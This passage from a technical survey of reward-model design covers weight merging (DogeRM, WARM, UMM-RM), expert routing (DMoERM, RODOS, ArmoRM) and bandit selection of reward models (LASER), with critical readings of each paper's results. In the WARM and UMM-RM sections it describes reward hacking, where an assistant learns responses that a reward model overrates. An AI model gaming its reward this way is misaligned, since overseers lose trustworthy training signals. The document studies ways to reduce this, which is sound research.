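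### What the merges gained and lost

Lin and colleagues tested the merged models on the original RewardBench and in best-of-16 selection among answers written by the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B. The best-of-16 questions came from GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, and MBPP, which contains beginners' Python exercises. The first five columns below give pairwise accuracy, and the last two give the share of problems that the chosen answer solved. All merges with one specialist use λ = 0.35.

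| | Maths | Code | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 reward model | 68.2 | 78.9 | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 35.3 | 17.2 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 85.7 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 40.7 | – |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 | – |
| Merged with code specialist | 71.8 | 84.3 | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | – | 17.2 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH and code specialist | 85.2 | 83.0 | – | – | – | 39.5 | 17.0 |
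| Mistral reward model | 55.0 | 93.5 | – | – | – | 44.2 | – |
| Merged with MAmmoTH2-Plus | 85.0 | 92.6 | – | – | – | 46.6 | – |

The gains on the mathematics pairs are far too large to be chance. RewardBench has 447 of these pairs, so the rise from 68.2 to 85.2 means 76 more correct rankings. But style could account for some of the gain, since only the correct solutions are human-written. GSM8K is a better test because one model wrote all sixteen candidate solutions. The merges with MetaMath and MAmmoTH gained 5.4 and 5.2 points there, each solving about 70 more of the 1,319 problems. MetaMath's developers built its training data partly from GSM8K's training problems, so MetaMath was unusually well matched to the test.

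The two measures often rank reward models differently. MAmmoTH beats MetaMath by 5.6 points on the pairs but is no better on GSM8K. The Mistral reward model, a public model built on a different 7-billion-parameter base, scores barely above chance on the mathematics pairs, yet it chooses correct answers on GSM8K more often than any merged LLaMA-2 model. Merging it with a Mistral-based mathematics specialist added 30 points on the pairs but only 2.4 on GSM8K. A developer who wants better answers should expect a gain closer to 2.4 points than to 30.

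Style is a less likely explanation for the gains in code, because the right and wrong programs are often nearly identical. One exercise is to calculate how many times a bucket must go down to empty a row of wells. The two solutions are identical except that the correct one rounds up and the faulty one rounds down. The original reward model preferred the faulty program, and merging corrected this. A merged model also made some new mistakes, such as preferring a derivative function that doesn't drop the constant term.

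It is less clear that these gains come from knowledge of programming. Lin and colleagues say a mathematics specialist helps most with mathematics and a code specialist with code. The RewardBench results fit the claim about mathematics, but merging in MetaMath, a mathematics specialist, raised accuracy on code to 85.7%, slightly above the 84.3% from the code specialist. Merging in both MAmmoTH and the code specialist, with shares of 0.2 each and 0.6 for the reward model, gave 83.0% on code, no better than MAmmoTH alone. Perhaps all three specialists add a general ability to follow exact reasoning.

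The flat result on MBPP is weak evidence for or against merging. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a low ceiling, since few of the sixteen candidates were ever correct. They sampled these programs at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's outputs nearly identical, whereas they used 1.0 for GSM8K. Even a perfect reward model could not have gained much by choosing among such similar candidates.

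The LLaMA-2 merges also did worse on Chat Hard and safety, where the original model was already below 50%. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points on Chat Hard, or 14 of 456 pairs, and by about one point on safety. None of these drops would be convincing alone, but all three single-specialist merges lost accuracy in both sections. The Mistral merge improved on Chat Hard and got worse on safety. One plausible cause is that averaging scales down everything the reward model learned from preferences, including what it learned about refusals. Lin and colleagues point instead to earlier evidence that removing safety data from a reward model's training improves its reasoning, which suggests that safety and reasoning may compete.

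### Choosing λ and the labels it requires

Lin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy fell when λ was large, and they recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. As λ rose, the average margin by which correct mathematical answers outscored incorrect ones first grew and then shrank. In code, the margin shrank throughout, even where accuracy improved. A developer might therefore have to rescale a merged reward model's scores before using them in reinforcement learning.

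DogeRM still needs a few labelled pairs to choose λ. Lin and colleagues used Auto-J Eval, which is labelled with GPT-4's preferences. The percentages they report imply about 32 mathematics pairs and 84 code pairs. The improvement in mathematics from 84.4% to 87.5% therefore amounts to one pair, and the merges with all three specialists scored the same. At this accuracy, 32 pairs give a standard error of more than 6 points. That is enough to detect a very bad λ, but not to tell whether 0.3 is better than 0.4.

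That may not matter much if the method tolerates a wide range of values. Lin and colleagues used 0.35 for every merge with a single specialist, and it improved mathematics with both LLaMA-2 and Mistral. A developer with no labelled pairs could adopt this value, but it comes from two closely related domains, and the developer could not tell whether the merge had helped or done damage. DogeRM replaces the large set of expert comparisons with a specialist trained on worked examples, although the original reward model still needed tens of thousands of general preferences.

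If a developer has to collect labelled pairs anyway, training on them might be a better use. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the original reward model on the Auto-J pairs:

| | RewardBench maths | RewardBench code | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.2 | 78.9 | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuned on Auto-J maths | 68.7 | 79.1 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Auto-J code | 66.9 | 78.8 | – |
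| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 84.1 | 40.5 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the Auto-J pairs, from 76.2% to 89.3% in code, but hardly changed the other results. The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because the training was so limited. It used batches of eight, a single pass through the data and a tenth of the original learning rate. With about 32 mathematics pairs, that meant only four updates. With longer training, the model might have done better, or it might only have memorised the pairs.

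*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with DogeRM, compares using a small labelled set to search for the best merging coefficients with using the same set to fine-tune the merged weights. The search can reach only linear combinations of the task vectors, while fine-tuning can change any weight. Fine-tuning gave better results on nine image tasks and four language tasks. For one image model merged by plain task arithmetic, it added 17.7 points. Almost all of the change in the weights lay outside the space of combinations, and the small part inside it contributed nothing to accuracy.

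Whether fine-tuning beat the coefficient search depended on the amount of data. With nine image tasks, fine-tuning did better even with one example for each of 856 classes. With two tasks and 53 classes, it could do worse when examples were very scarce. Yang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between flexibility and overfitting, since millions of weights overfit more easily than one coefficient. The 32 mathematics pairs in Auto-J would be at the scarce end, while a few hundred might be enough to make fine-tuning worthwhile. That threshold could well be higher for reward models, because none of the models in these experiments was a scalar reward model and a preference pair carries less information than a class label. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned only the unmerged reward model, so the most promising combination, fine-tuning the merged model, remains untried.

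Unlabelled text might replace labelled pairs for choosing the coefficients. *Expert Merging* (2025) chooses a separate coefficient for each layer so that the merged model's hidden states and outputs match each specialist's on text from that specialist's domain. In a reward model, this would bring the hidden states closer to the mathematics model's, but it would not ensure that the scalar head produces better rankings from them.

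### Beyond mathematics and code

Lin and colleagues did not test law, medicine or finance. They used only models with 7 billion parameters and did not use a merged reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

The four DogeRM authors extended the method to images in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They merged a text-only reward model with a Llama model that can process images, aiming to apply preferences learned from text to judgments about pictures. They compared plain averaging with task arithmetic, which can add both task vectors at full strength, and with two methods for reducing interference. TIES drops small changes and those whose signs conflict, while DARE drops changes at random and scales up the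 rest. They used 400 labelled pairs to choose the settings.

| | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Text-only reward model | 38.9 | 42.6 |
| Vision model as judge | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| Plain averaging | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 |

VL-RewardBench contains preference pairs about images, and TextVQA asks about text that appears in photographs. The merged models outscored both original models on these tests, and removing the images lowered their scores, so the gains did not come from text alone. But plain averaging, the method used in DogeRM, was the weakest merge on both tests and barely beat random choice on the preference pairs. The merged models scored within a few points of the text-only reward model on the harder MMMU-Pro questions. The best settings also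 differed between benchmarks, which weakens the case for using 0.35 everywhere, and the paper concludes that a merge needs a carefully chosen validation set.

A developer who downloads a specialist seldom knows how it was trained, and this may affect the merge. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, derived an upper bound on how much the merged weights would change if one training example were different:

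$$16\,\eta^2\sum_i \lambda_i K_i\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}+\frac{3b_i\,\zeta_i^2}{n_i}\right)$$

For specialist i, λ is its share in the merge, K the number of training steps, n the number of training examples and b the batch size. η is the learning rate, σ² measures noise in the gradients, and ζ² measures how much the specialist's task conflicts with the average task. More training improves each specialist but also raises this bound, so training a specialist for too long can make the merged model worse. In the experiments with ResNet image classifiers, the merged model's loss either rose or fell steadily between 1,000 and 4,000 steps, depending on the network. Both results are consistent with the theory, so the experiments were not a very demanding test of it. The theory also concerns a merged model's average performance on all the specialists' tasks, whereas a merged reward model only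 has to rank responses.

Many specialists in 2026 have also been trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that explanations of why merging works have mostly covered models trained by imitation. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) examined merges of specialists trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The merged models were more likely to find solutions that the base model could already reach, but they did not solve a measurably wider range of problems. Those models write answers instead of scoring them, but if reward models behave similarly, merging would be most useful where the pre-trained model already has much of the relevant knowledge.

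Instead of averaging weights, *RM-OPD* (2026) trains a separate generative reward model for each domain, then trains a single student on critiques the student writes itself, guided by the matching specialist's token probabilities. The paper reports that the student roughly matches the specialists in safety, mathematics and code. This method requires a specialist reward model in each domain, which DogeRM is meant to avoid.

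Law would be a demanding test of DogeRM because legal standards for a good answer differ from those of chat, as in the example of the tenant's deposit. A legal specialist trained on solicitors' letters may have learned to ask which jurisdiction applies, so its weights would contain some of these standards as well as knowledge of the law. But the merged model keeps the reward head trained on chat preferences and most of the weight changes from that training, and DogeRM includes no step that trains it to score the cautious reply higher. This difficulty does not arise in mathematics, because chat annotators and mathematicians both prefer a correct answer.

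### WARM: averaging reward models for robustness

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues also average weights, but for a different purpose. Their method, WARM (weight averaged reward models), trains several reward models from one language model on the same preference pairs. The runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and some start from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning. WARM then averages all their weights equally, including those of the heads. Because the runs use the same data, averaging them adds no knowledge of a new domain.

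Averaging reward models is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which an assistant learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. In the paper's summarisation experiments, an assistant trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic stand-in for human preference. Averaging more reward models delayed the point at which further training made the assistant worse. *UMM-RM* (2025) has the same aim, but trains several experts within one reward model and merges them back into an ordinary dense one.

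Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of averaging weights to reduced memorisation of wrong labels. Each run memorises some of these labels in its own way, and averaging the weights preserves mainly what the runs have in common. Suppose one run has memorised a mislabelled pair through two weights in successive layers, both equal to 1, and their product affects the score. In a second run, both weights are 0. Averaging the two runs' scores leaves half of the error, but averaging their weights leaves 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter. A pattern that both runs learned, with weights of 1 in each, stays at full strength.

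The same arithmetic works against DogeRM because only one of the two models has the valuable knowledge. At λ = 0.35, a skill that the specialist learned by raising two such weights from zero keeps 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%, of its strength. The loss is smaller if the specialist strengthened something already present in the pre-trained model. For example, if fine-tuning raised both weights from 1 to 2, their product rose from 1 to 4. The merged weights are 1.35 each, so their product is 1.82, which keeps 27% of the increase. Real networks have many interacting paths, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that merging should work better in a field the base model already partly knows than in one it has hardly encountered.

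## DMoERM and RODOS: a separate expert for each domain

Averaging the weights of two models weakens whatever only one of them has learned. A developer can avoid this by keeping a separate expert for each domain, which can be a whole reward model or part of one. A router decides which expert scores a given input. If the experts share no trainable weights, training one cannot damage another. However, the developer has to store several experts, find comparisons in every domain and rely on the router to choose the right expert for each prompt.

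### How a router divides the work

A model built this way is a mixture of experts, a design that dates from the early 1990s. For an input x, the router gives each expert a weight G, and the output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs E:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The router is usually a small network that scores every expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In a dense mixture, all the experts run. Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest scores (a single expert in top-1 routing), so adding experts makes the model larger but hardly slower.

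Suppose a tenant asks how much interest a landlord can charge on late rent. The router gives the law expert a score of 2, the mathematics expert 1 and the chat expert 0. One response calculates the interest correctly but ignores a legal limit on it, so the mathematics expert rates it higher than the law expert does.

| | Law | Mathematics | Chat | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | −1 | 3 | 2 | |
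| Weights, dense | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Weights, top-2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Weights, top-1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Using the dense or top-2 score assumes that a point from the mathematics expert is worth the same as a point from the law expert. The Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this if the experts were trained separately. Top-1 routing avoids the problem when the responses being ranked answer the same prompt, because one expert scores them all. The problem can return in reinforcement learning, where a domain may have more influence on the assistant if its expert's scores span a wider range.

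Many large language models also contain mixtures of experts, but their experts are layers inside the network, and the router chooses among them for every token. The router learns with the rest of the network, and the training loss reflects only the experts it chose. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the chosen experts in four language models with alternatives that needed the same amount of compute. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, there were consistently better choices that the router did not select.

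A developer who knows each training prompt's domain can train the router on those domain labels instead. Routing then becomes ordinary classification, although a prompt's domain is only a rough guide to which expert would judge it best.

### One roleplay prompt through DMoERM

Quan used domain labels in DMoERM, which has two layers of experts. The outer layer uses top-1 routing to choose one of five task models, and each task model is a dense mixture of experts.

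Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a gruff sea captain, then writes as a cabin boy who is frightened of a storm. One response, in the captain's voice, tells the boy to hold the lantern and stay close. Another lists five techniques for managing anxiety. DMoERM scores each response as follows:

1. A small frozen classifier assigns the input to roleplay. The other categories are chitchat, text creation, objective questions and subjective questions, and their models do not run.
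2. Six experts in the roleplay model process the conversation and the response. Each represents one aspect of quality: personality and emotional investment, conversational sense, empathy, the relationship between the characters, individual traits, or richness of content. The experts share a 1.8-billion-parameter base model, but each has its own LoRA adapter and produces its own internal representation z.
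3. A small two-layer network takes all six representations and returns a single score between 0 and 1:

$$r=\sigma\big(W_1\,\text{PReLU}(W_0\,[z_0;\dots;z_5]+B_0)+B_1\big)$$

PReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned factor, which lets the network learn combinations of the six scores that a weighted average could not express. For example, rich content might count in a response's favour only when the character would plausibly talk at length. The list of techniques could then lose despite scoring well on content.

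Each adapter changes weights throughout the base model, so scoring one response takes six passes through it. DMoERM saves computation only by running just one of its five task models for each response.

### Three training phases and an outside judge

Quan trains each task model in three phases. The roleplay results show what each phase adds:

| Phase | Weights trained | Labels | Accuracy on roleplay test pairs |
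|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole base model | People's overall preferences, on 60% of the pairs | 56% |
| 2 | One LoRA adapter and output layer per aspect | Ernie Bot's preferences on that aspect, on all the pairs | 80–86%, measured against Ernie Bot's labels |
| 3 | The two-layer network only | People's overall preferences, on the other 40% | 68% |

The higher accuracy in phase 2 partly reflects an easier test. Ernie Bot, a language model from Baidu, compared the two responses in each pair on one aspect at a time. Quan had it make each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and kept only the pairs on which the two answers agreed. This removed many close calls from the training and test labels.

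Both the 56% and the 68% measure agreement with people's preferences. The extra 40% of the human labels cannot explain the increase, since a single reward model trained on all the roleplay data reached only 57.6%. The aspect labels are a more likely cause. They also bring in knowledge from a much larger model, so the small model is partly learning from a large one.

To save money, Quan showed Ernie Bot only the latest message and the two responses when collecting labels. Roleplay conversations in the dataset average 5.3 turns, so Ernie Bot judged how well a response expressed the characters' relationship without seeing most of what they had said to each other. The labels still helped, which suggests that they don't have to be very accurate, or that an aspect such as empathy can largely be judged from the response alone.

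### How much the separation of domains contributes

Quan compared DMoERM with ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starts. The ensembles combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In another comparison, Quan removed the outer router and trained one mixture on all the data.

| 1.8-billion-parameter models | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation | Overall |
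|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 62.0 | 58.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 62.3 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| Ensemble, mean minus penalty | 61.8 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| DMoERM without the outer router | 66.5 | 63.2 | 68.3 | 67.0 |
| DMoERM | 68.2 | 66.4 | 71.9 | 70.7 |

DMoERM beats the single reward model by 12.5 points overall, and by 8.8 points without the outer router. Separating the domains can therefore account for at most 3.7 points, or 30% of the gain. Even that is an overestimate, because the version without the router also uses the same five generic aspects for every prompt (following the user's intent, logic, conversational sense, richness and readability), whereas the full version uses aspects chosen for each category.

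The category results make it possible to estimate the two effects separately. Quan notes that the overall figures come from models trained on all the data, which implies that the category figures come from models trained on one category each. On that reading, mixtures with the generic aspects, trained separately for each category, average 67.7% when weighted by category size. The gain then breaks down like this:

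| Change | Accuracy after the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 58.2 | |
| Use an ensemble of five | 62.6 | 4.4 |
| Train each member on an aspect and learn how to combine them | 67.0 | 4.4 |
| Train separately for each category | 67.7 | 0.7 |
| Choose the aspects for each category | 70.7 | 3.0 |

The last two gains are 0.8 and 2.9 points for 7-billion-parameter models, and 0.8 and 2.8 for 14-billion ones. Separating the training data therefore seems to help very little by itself, which fits the doubts about Quan's cross-training table. The outer router is useful mainly because it lets each domain have its own standards. For example, it makes sense to measure empathy in roleplay but not in answers to factual questions. The order of the steps affects how much of the gain is attributed to each, and the breakdown assumes that the test set has the same mix of categories as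 the full dataset.

Aspect labels also take work to collect, so Quan compared the methods using the same total number of labels. The version without the outer router used one-sixth of the pairs, each with one overall label and five aspect labels, while the other methods used every pair with one label. It reached 64.1%, against 62.6% for the best ensemble and 58.2% for the single model. This result would be useful for a field with few examples if people had to supply all the labels. Quan found that rating the aspects first slowed annotators by only about 10% and raised their agreement by 5 points, though the agreement figure comes from just 200 pairs.

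DMoERM also led to better responses from the assistant. Quan used the reward models for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning in roleplay, then asked annotators to rank the results for 100 prompts at each checkpoint. By the final checkpoint, they preferred DMoERM's results to the ensembles' about 87% of the time with best-of-N and 68% with reinforcement learning.

Labelling the whole dataset with Ernie Bot cost about $3,000. Training one task model took about 80 GPU-hours, eight times as long as an ordinary reward model of the same size. Human data is the larger obstacle in a new domain. DMoERM makes better use of comparisons from a domain but still needs them, and even the smallest of Quan's five categories has 3,315 items with human rankings, far more than most expert fields can provide. A law firm would also need solicitors to decide which aspects matter and an outside model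 that could judge those aspects.

### MoRE, RODOS and ARLISS

Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, tested the separation of domains without any aspect labels. They built three designs on DeBERTaV3, a family of small language models designed to classify text instead of writing it:

- MoRE puts a router and several experts near the end of a single reward model. The router uses the best two experts for each input and trains on all the data along with the rest of the model.
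- RODOS trains a complete reward model for each domain. A separate model of the same size learns to recognise the domain of a prompt and sends it to the matching reward model.
- ARLISS does the same with LoRA adapters. It keeps one copy of the base model in memory, loads the router's adapter to identify the domain, then switches to that domain's adapter to produce the score.

The five "domains" are five datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Reddit answers from SHP, sentence endings from HellaSwag, synthetic instructions from Dahoas, and conversations from Open Assistant. The table compares the versions built on the 185-million-parameter base model with single reward models of two sizes. Accuracies are averages over the five datasets and five random seeds.

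| | Parameters, millions | Average accuracy | Seconds to train for one pass | Seconds to score one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single large model | 435 | 69.7 | 17,392 | 0.08 |
| Single base model | 185 | 69.5 | – | – |
| MoRE | 207 | 69.6 | 5,010 | 0.04 |
| RODOS | 1,110 | 70.0 | 7,355 | 0.08 |
| ARLISS | 197 | 69.8 | 7,067 | 0.19 |

Namgoong and colleagues treat accuracies less than 2 points apart as statistically similar. By that standard, all five models are tied, so the averages don't support their claim that their methods generally outperform the baseline.

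Two of the datasets also make differences between the models harder to see, because every model scores about 50% on HellaSwag and more than 99% on Dahoas. Even a RODOS expert trained only on HellaSwag's 20,000 examples did no better than chance, which suggests a problem with the training or with how the dataset was converted into pairs. On the other three datasets, the averages still differ by only about a point: 65.8% for the single base model, 66.1% for MoRE, 66.4% for ARLISS and 66.9% for RODOS.

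There may be a benefit on SHP, where RODOS and ARLISS beat a single model of the same size in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Results on Open Assistant, which supplies only 4% of the training pairs, were mixed. In the smallest version of RODOS, the Open Assistant expert scored 2.5 points below the single model. Separation may hurt small domains more because their experts no longer learn from the other datasets.

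The designs have clearer advantages in size. MoRE and ARLISS match the large model with less than half its parameters, although the single base model does almost as well and is even smaller. Comparing ARLISS with RODOS is more meaningful. ARLISS provides five domain experts and a router, has 82% fewer parameters than RODOS, and is similarly accurate. It is the slowest of the designs, at 0.19 seconds per input, because it switches adapters.

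The reported saving in training time is less convincing. Namgoong and colleagues say their methods cut training time by about 63%, but they compare base models with the large model, which had to use batches of 8 instead of 32 because of memory limits. They did not time the single base model. The five reward models in RODOS took 4,929 seconds altogether, and since together they cover the same data once, a single base model should take about as long. MoRE's time of 5,010 seconds supports that estimate. Training the RODOS router took another 2,426 seconds, so RODOS probably takes about half again as long to train as a single model of the same size.

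RODOS and ARLISS save training time later, when a developer adds a domain. The developer trains a new expert and updates the router, but leaves the existing experts unchanged. Going by the paper's timings, adding a dataset the size of Open Assistant to RODOS would take 235 seconds for the expert and about 2,400 for the router, roughly half the time needed to retrain a single base model on all the data. A simpler classifier could probably replace the router, which takes up most of that time. Namgoong and colleagues did not test the approach by adding a domain to a finished system. The existing experts would still give the same scores, but the updated router could send some prompts from the old domains to the wrong expert.

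### ArmoRM: choosing the standards for each prompt

ArmoRM applies routing to aspects of quality instead of domains. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, froze an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained a linear layer to predict 19 ratings, which serve as the experts. The ratings include correctness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability.

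This layer is trained on ratings, which hold more information than preference pairs. For example, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3 when a developer converts the ratings into preferences. The ratings came from eight datasets, and no response had all 19 ratings, so the loss ignores the missing ones.

A small gating network takes the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each rating. For a prompt about how to pick a lock, it might assign 0.8 to safety and 0.2 to helpfulness. A response that explains how, rated 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, gets a weighted score of 0.26. A refusal rated 1.0 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness gets 0.86. If the weights were reversed, as they might be for a harmless prompt, the first response would get 0.74 and the refusal 0.44.

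Before combining the ratings, ArmoRM corrects them for length, because most of them rise with verbosity. It subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The developers chose each λ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on UltraFeedback. They then trained the gate on about a million preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

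The original reward model scored 83.6 on RewardBench, and ArmoRM scored 89.0. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on Chat Hard and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. Since the network below the new layers was frozen, the information behind these gains must already have been in its representations. The experiment does not show how much the gate contributed, because there is no version with the same data and fixed weights instead of the gate. The gate's training data also included 80,000 pairs about mathematical reasoning, which may explain part of the gain on the reasoning section.

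ArmoRM takes much less compute to run than DMoERM because one pass through the network produces all 19 ratings. But it can adapt only by changing the weights on those ratings. If none of them reflects whether a legal answer includes a question about jurisdiction, no choice of weights will add that criterion.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, provide some evidence of this limit. They adapted several reward models to each of seven attributes, such as humour, storytelling and scientific rigour, using 50 labelled pairs per attribute. ArmoRM, whose ratings don't cover humour or storytelling, gained only 0.6 points on average, ending at 42.9%.

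They also found that a mixture can have many experts that differ little from one another. The usual training method gave each expert almost the same weight on every prompt. On SHP, the average entropy of the weights was 0.996, where 1 means equal weights, and the experts tended to agree with one another. Their alternative adds three penalties to the loss. The first encourages the router to concentrate on a few experts for each prompt, the second keeps all experts in use across the dataset, and the third discourages experts from producing similar score differences.

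These penalties lowered accuracy on SHP from 72.9% to 70.2% but made the mixture far easier to adapt. In the test with 50 pairs, which changed only the router, accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. The same architecture trained without the penalties gained 9.6 points, to 53.5%. *MiCRo* (2025), an earlier method that also trains its router on 50 labelled examples per attribute, gained 9.4 points in this comparison. The attributes are different standards for judging similar text, so the test does not show how well the mixture would adapt if its experts lacked knowledge of a new field.

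This may also help explain MoRE's weak results, since its router had no domain labels and nothing required its experts to specialise. But MoRE uses a different kind of router, and Namgoong and colleagues did not report how it divided the data.

### UMM-RM: training experts and merging them again

Fu and Xue, who designed *UMM-RM* to reduce reward hacking, argue that separate experts can make the problem worse. Each expert learns from fewer examples, so it may come to reward a superficial feature, such as length. If the router keeps choosing that expert, the assistant can exploit the flaw.

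Their method starts with a language model and replaces feed-forward layers with eight identical copies. One copy is a shared expert that processes every token with a fixed weight α, usually 0.75. The router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token and divides the remaining weight among them. After training on preference pairs, the method merges the eight copies into one layer:

$$\Theta^{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\Theta_0+\sum_{e=1}^{7}\bar g_e\,\Theta_e,\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7}\bar g_e=1-\alpha$$

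Here Θ₀ holds the shared expert's weights, and the seven merging weights g are learned from 1,000 preference pairs. The result is an ordinary reward model with no router. The copies began with identical weights, which averaging requires.

Fu and Xue trained assistants against these reward models and judged the responses with a larger "gold" reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the score being optimised kept rising while the gold score rose briefly and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, the gold score also fell after its peak but ended much higher. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the final assistants. The assistant trained with six-expert UMM-RM won 36.4% of comparisons against the one trained with an ordinary reward model, lost 21.3% and tied the rest.

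Merging did not always give the best protection. With six active experts, the unmerged mixture's gold score generally kept rising, while the merged model's reached a higher peak and then declined. Merging's main advantage is speed. The merged model and an ordinary reward model each process a batch in 382 milliseconds, compared with 914 for the unmerged mixture and 1,544 for an ensemble of four. Training the merged model takes about twice as long as training an ordinary reward model.

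The paper also reports better preference accuracy, but from a very low base:

| | Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Helpful | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, ordinary reward model | 38.6 | 65.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B, UMM-RM with six experts | 50.8 | 67.2 | 58.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B, ordinary reward model | 48.0 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B, UMM-RM with six experts | 55.2 | 54.8 | 57.8 |

The largest gain, 12.2 points, raises the Qwen model from well below chance to about chance. The tests on Anthropic's data use 500 pairs each, so the 1.4-point gain in Qwen's helpfulness score represents only seven pairs.

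None of these tests measures adaptation to a new domain, and the merge would be poorly suited to it. The seven routed experts together receive a quarter of the final weight, or 3.6% each if it is split equally. Learning the merging weights is unlikely to change these shares much, because training lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. With the Adam optimizer used elsewhere in the paper, that would move each underlying parameter by only about 0.02. If one expert had learned something about law that the others had not, the merged model would lose nearly all of it. The developer would also no longer have a separate legal expert to update.

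## BayesianRouter: choosing among existing reward models pair by pair

DMoERM and RODOS train their own experts, which requires comparisons from every domain. A developer can avoid this by choosing among published reward models, since different models lead in different domains. Wu and Lu tested four small models on RewardBench 2. GRM-Llama3.2, with 3 billion parameters, ranked the most pairs correctly in factuality and focus. GRM-gemma2, with 2 billion, led in safety, and a Skywork model with only 0.6 billion led in mathematics and precise instructions.

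All four models could label every pair, with the majority vote deciding the label. That takes four times as many model calls as using one model, and three models that are weak in a subject can outvote the one that is good at it. Routing calls only one model for each pair. Learning which model to call is hard because nobody has labelled the new responses an assistant writes during training.

### LASER picks one reward model per batch

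Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who learns about a machine only by playing it. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) risks missing a better one, while trying the others (exploration) costs money. In LASER the machines are reward models, and training repeats four steps:

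1. The router takes a batch of 16 prompts and averages the assistant's internal representations of them into one vector, c.
2. An algorithm called LinUCB chooses the reward model k with the highest value of

$$c^\top\theta_k+\alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$$

3. The chosen model ranks the assistant's responses to those prompts, and the assistant trains on the resulting preference pairs, usually with DPO.
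4. The router receives a payout, which is minus the assistant's training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then updates θ and A for the model it chose.

The first term in the formula is the predicted reward for choosing a given reward model. The matrix A records the batches on which the router has used that model, so the second term is large when the router has seldom tried the model on similar prompts. The constant α sets how much the router explores.

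Nguyen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on commonsense questions, GSM8K and MMLU exam questions, using a pool of four 7-billion-parameter reward models. The model's average accuracy was 76.3% when trained with LASER, compared with 75.1% with the best single reward model, 74.7% with random selection and 73.7% with the average of all four scores. On GSM8K, training took half as long with LASER as with averaged scores. On WildChat, a collection of real user prompts, LASER chose a Qwen model for about half of the mathematical prompts but favoured two other models for creative writing.

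However, matching reward models to prompts cannot explain LASER's gains on the three question sets. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the prompts, and it averaged 76.4%.

Wu and Lu describe three weaknesses in LASER. Prompts in the same batch may need different reward models. LinUCB explores too little, and in their experiments it often settled on a single model after a few batches. LASER also starts with no information about the models, so it wastes early training on poor choices.

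Nguyen and colleagues' results soften some of this criticism. Choosing a model for each prompt worked about as well as choosing one per batch of 16, and each of their WildChat batches contained only one category of prompt. Starting with a bandit already trained on WildChat did not improve accuracy on the question sets (76.2%). But Nguyen and colleagues trained for ten iterations, long enough to make up for a bad start, whereas Wu and Lu make a single pass through the data.

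### How BayesianRouter learns which model to call

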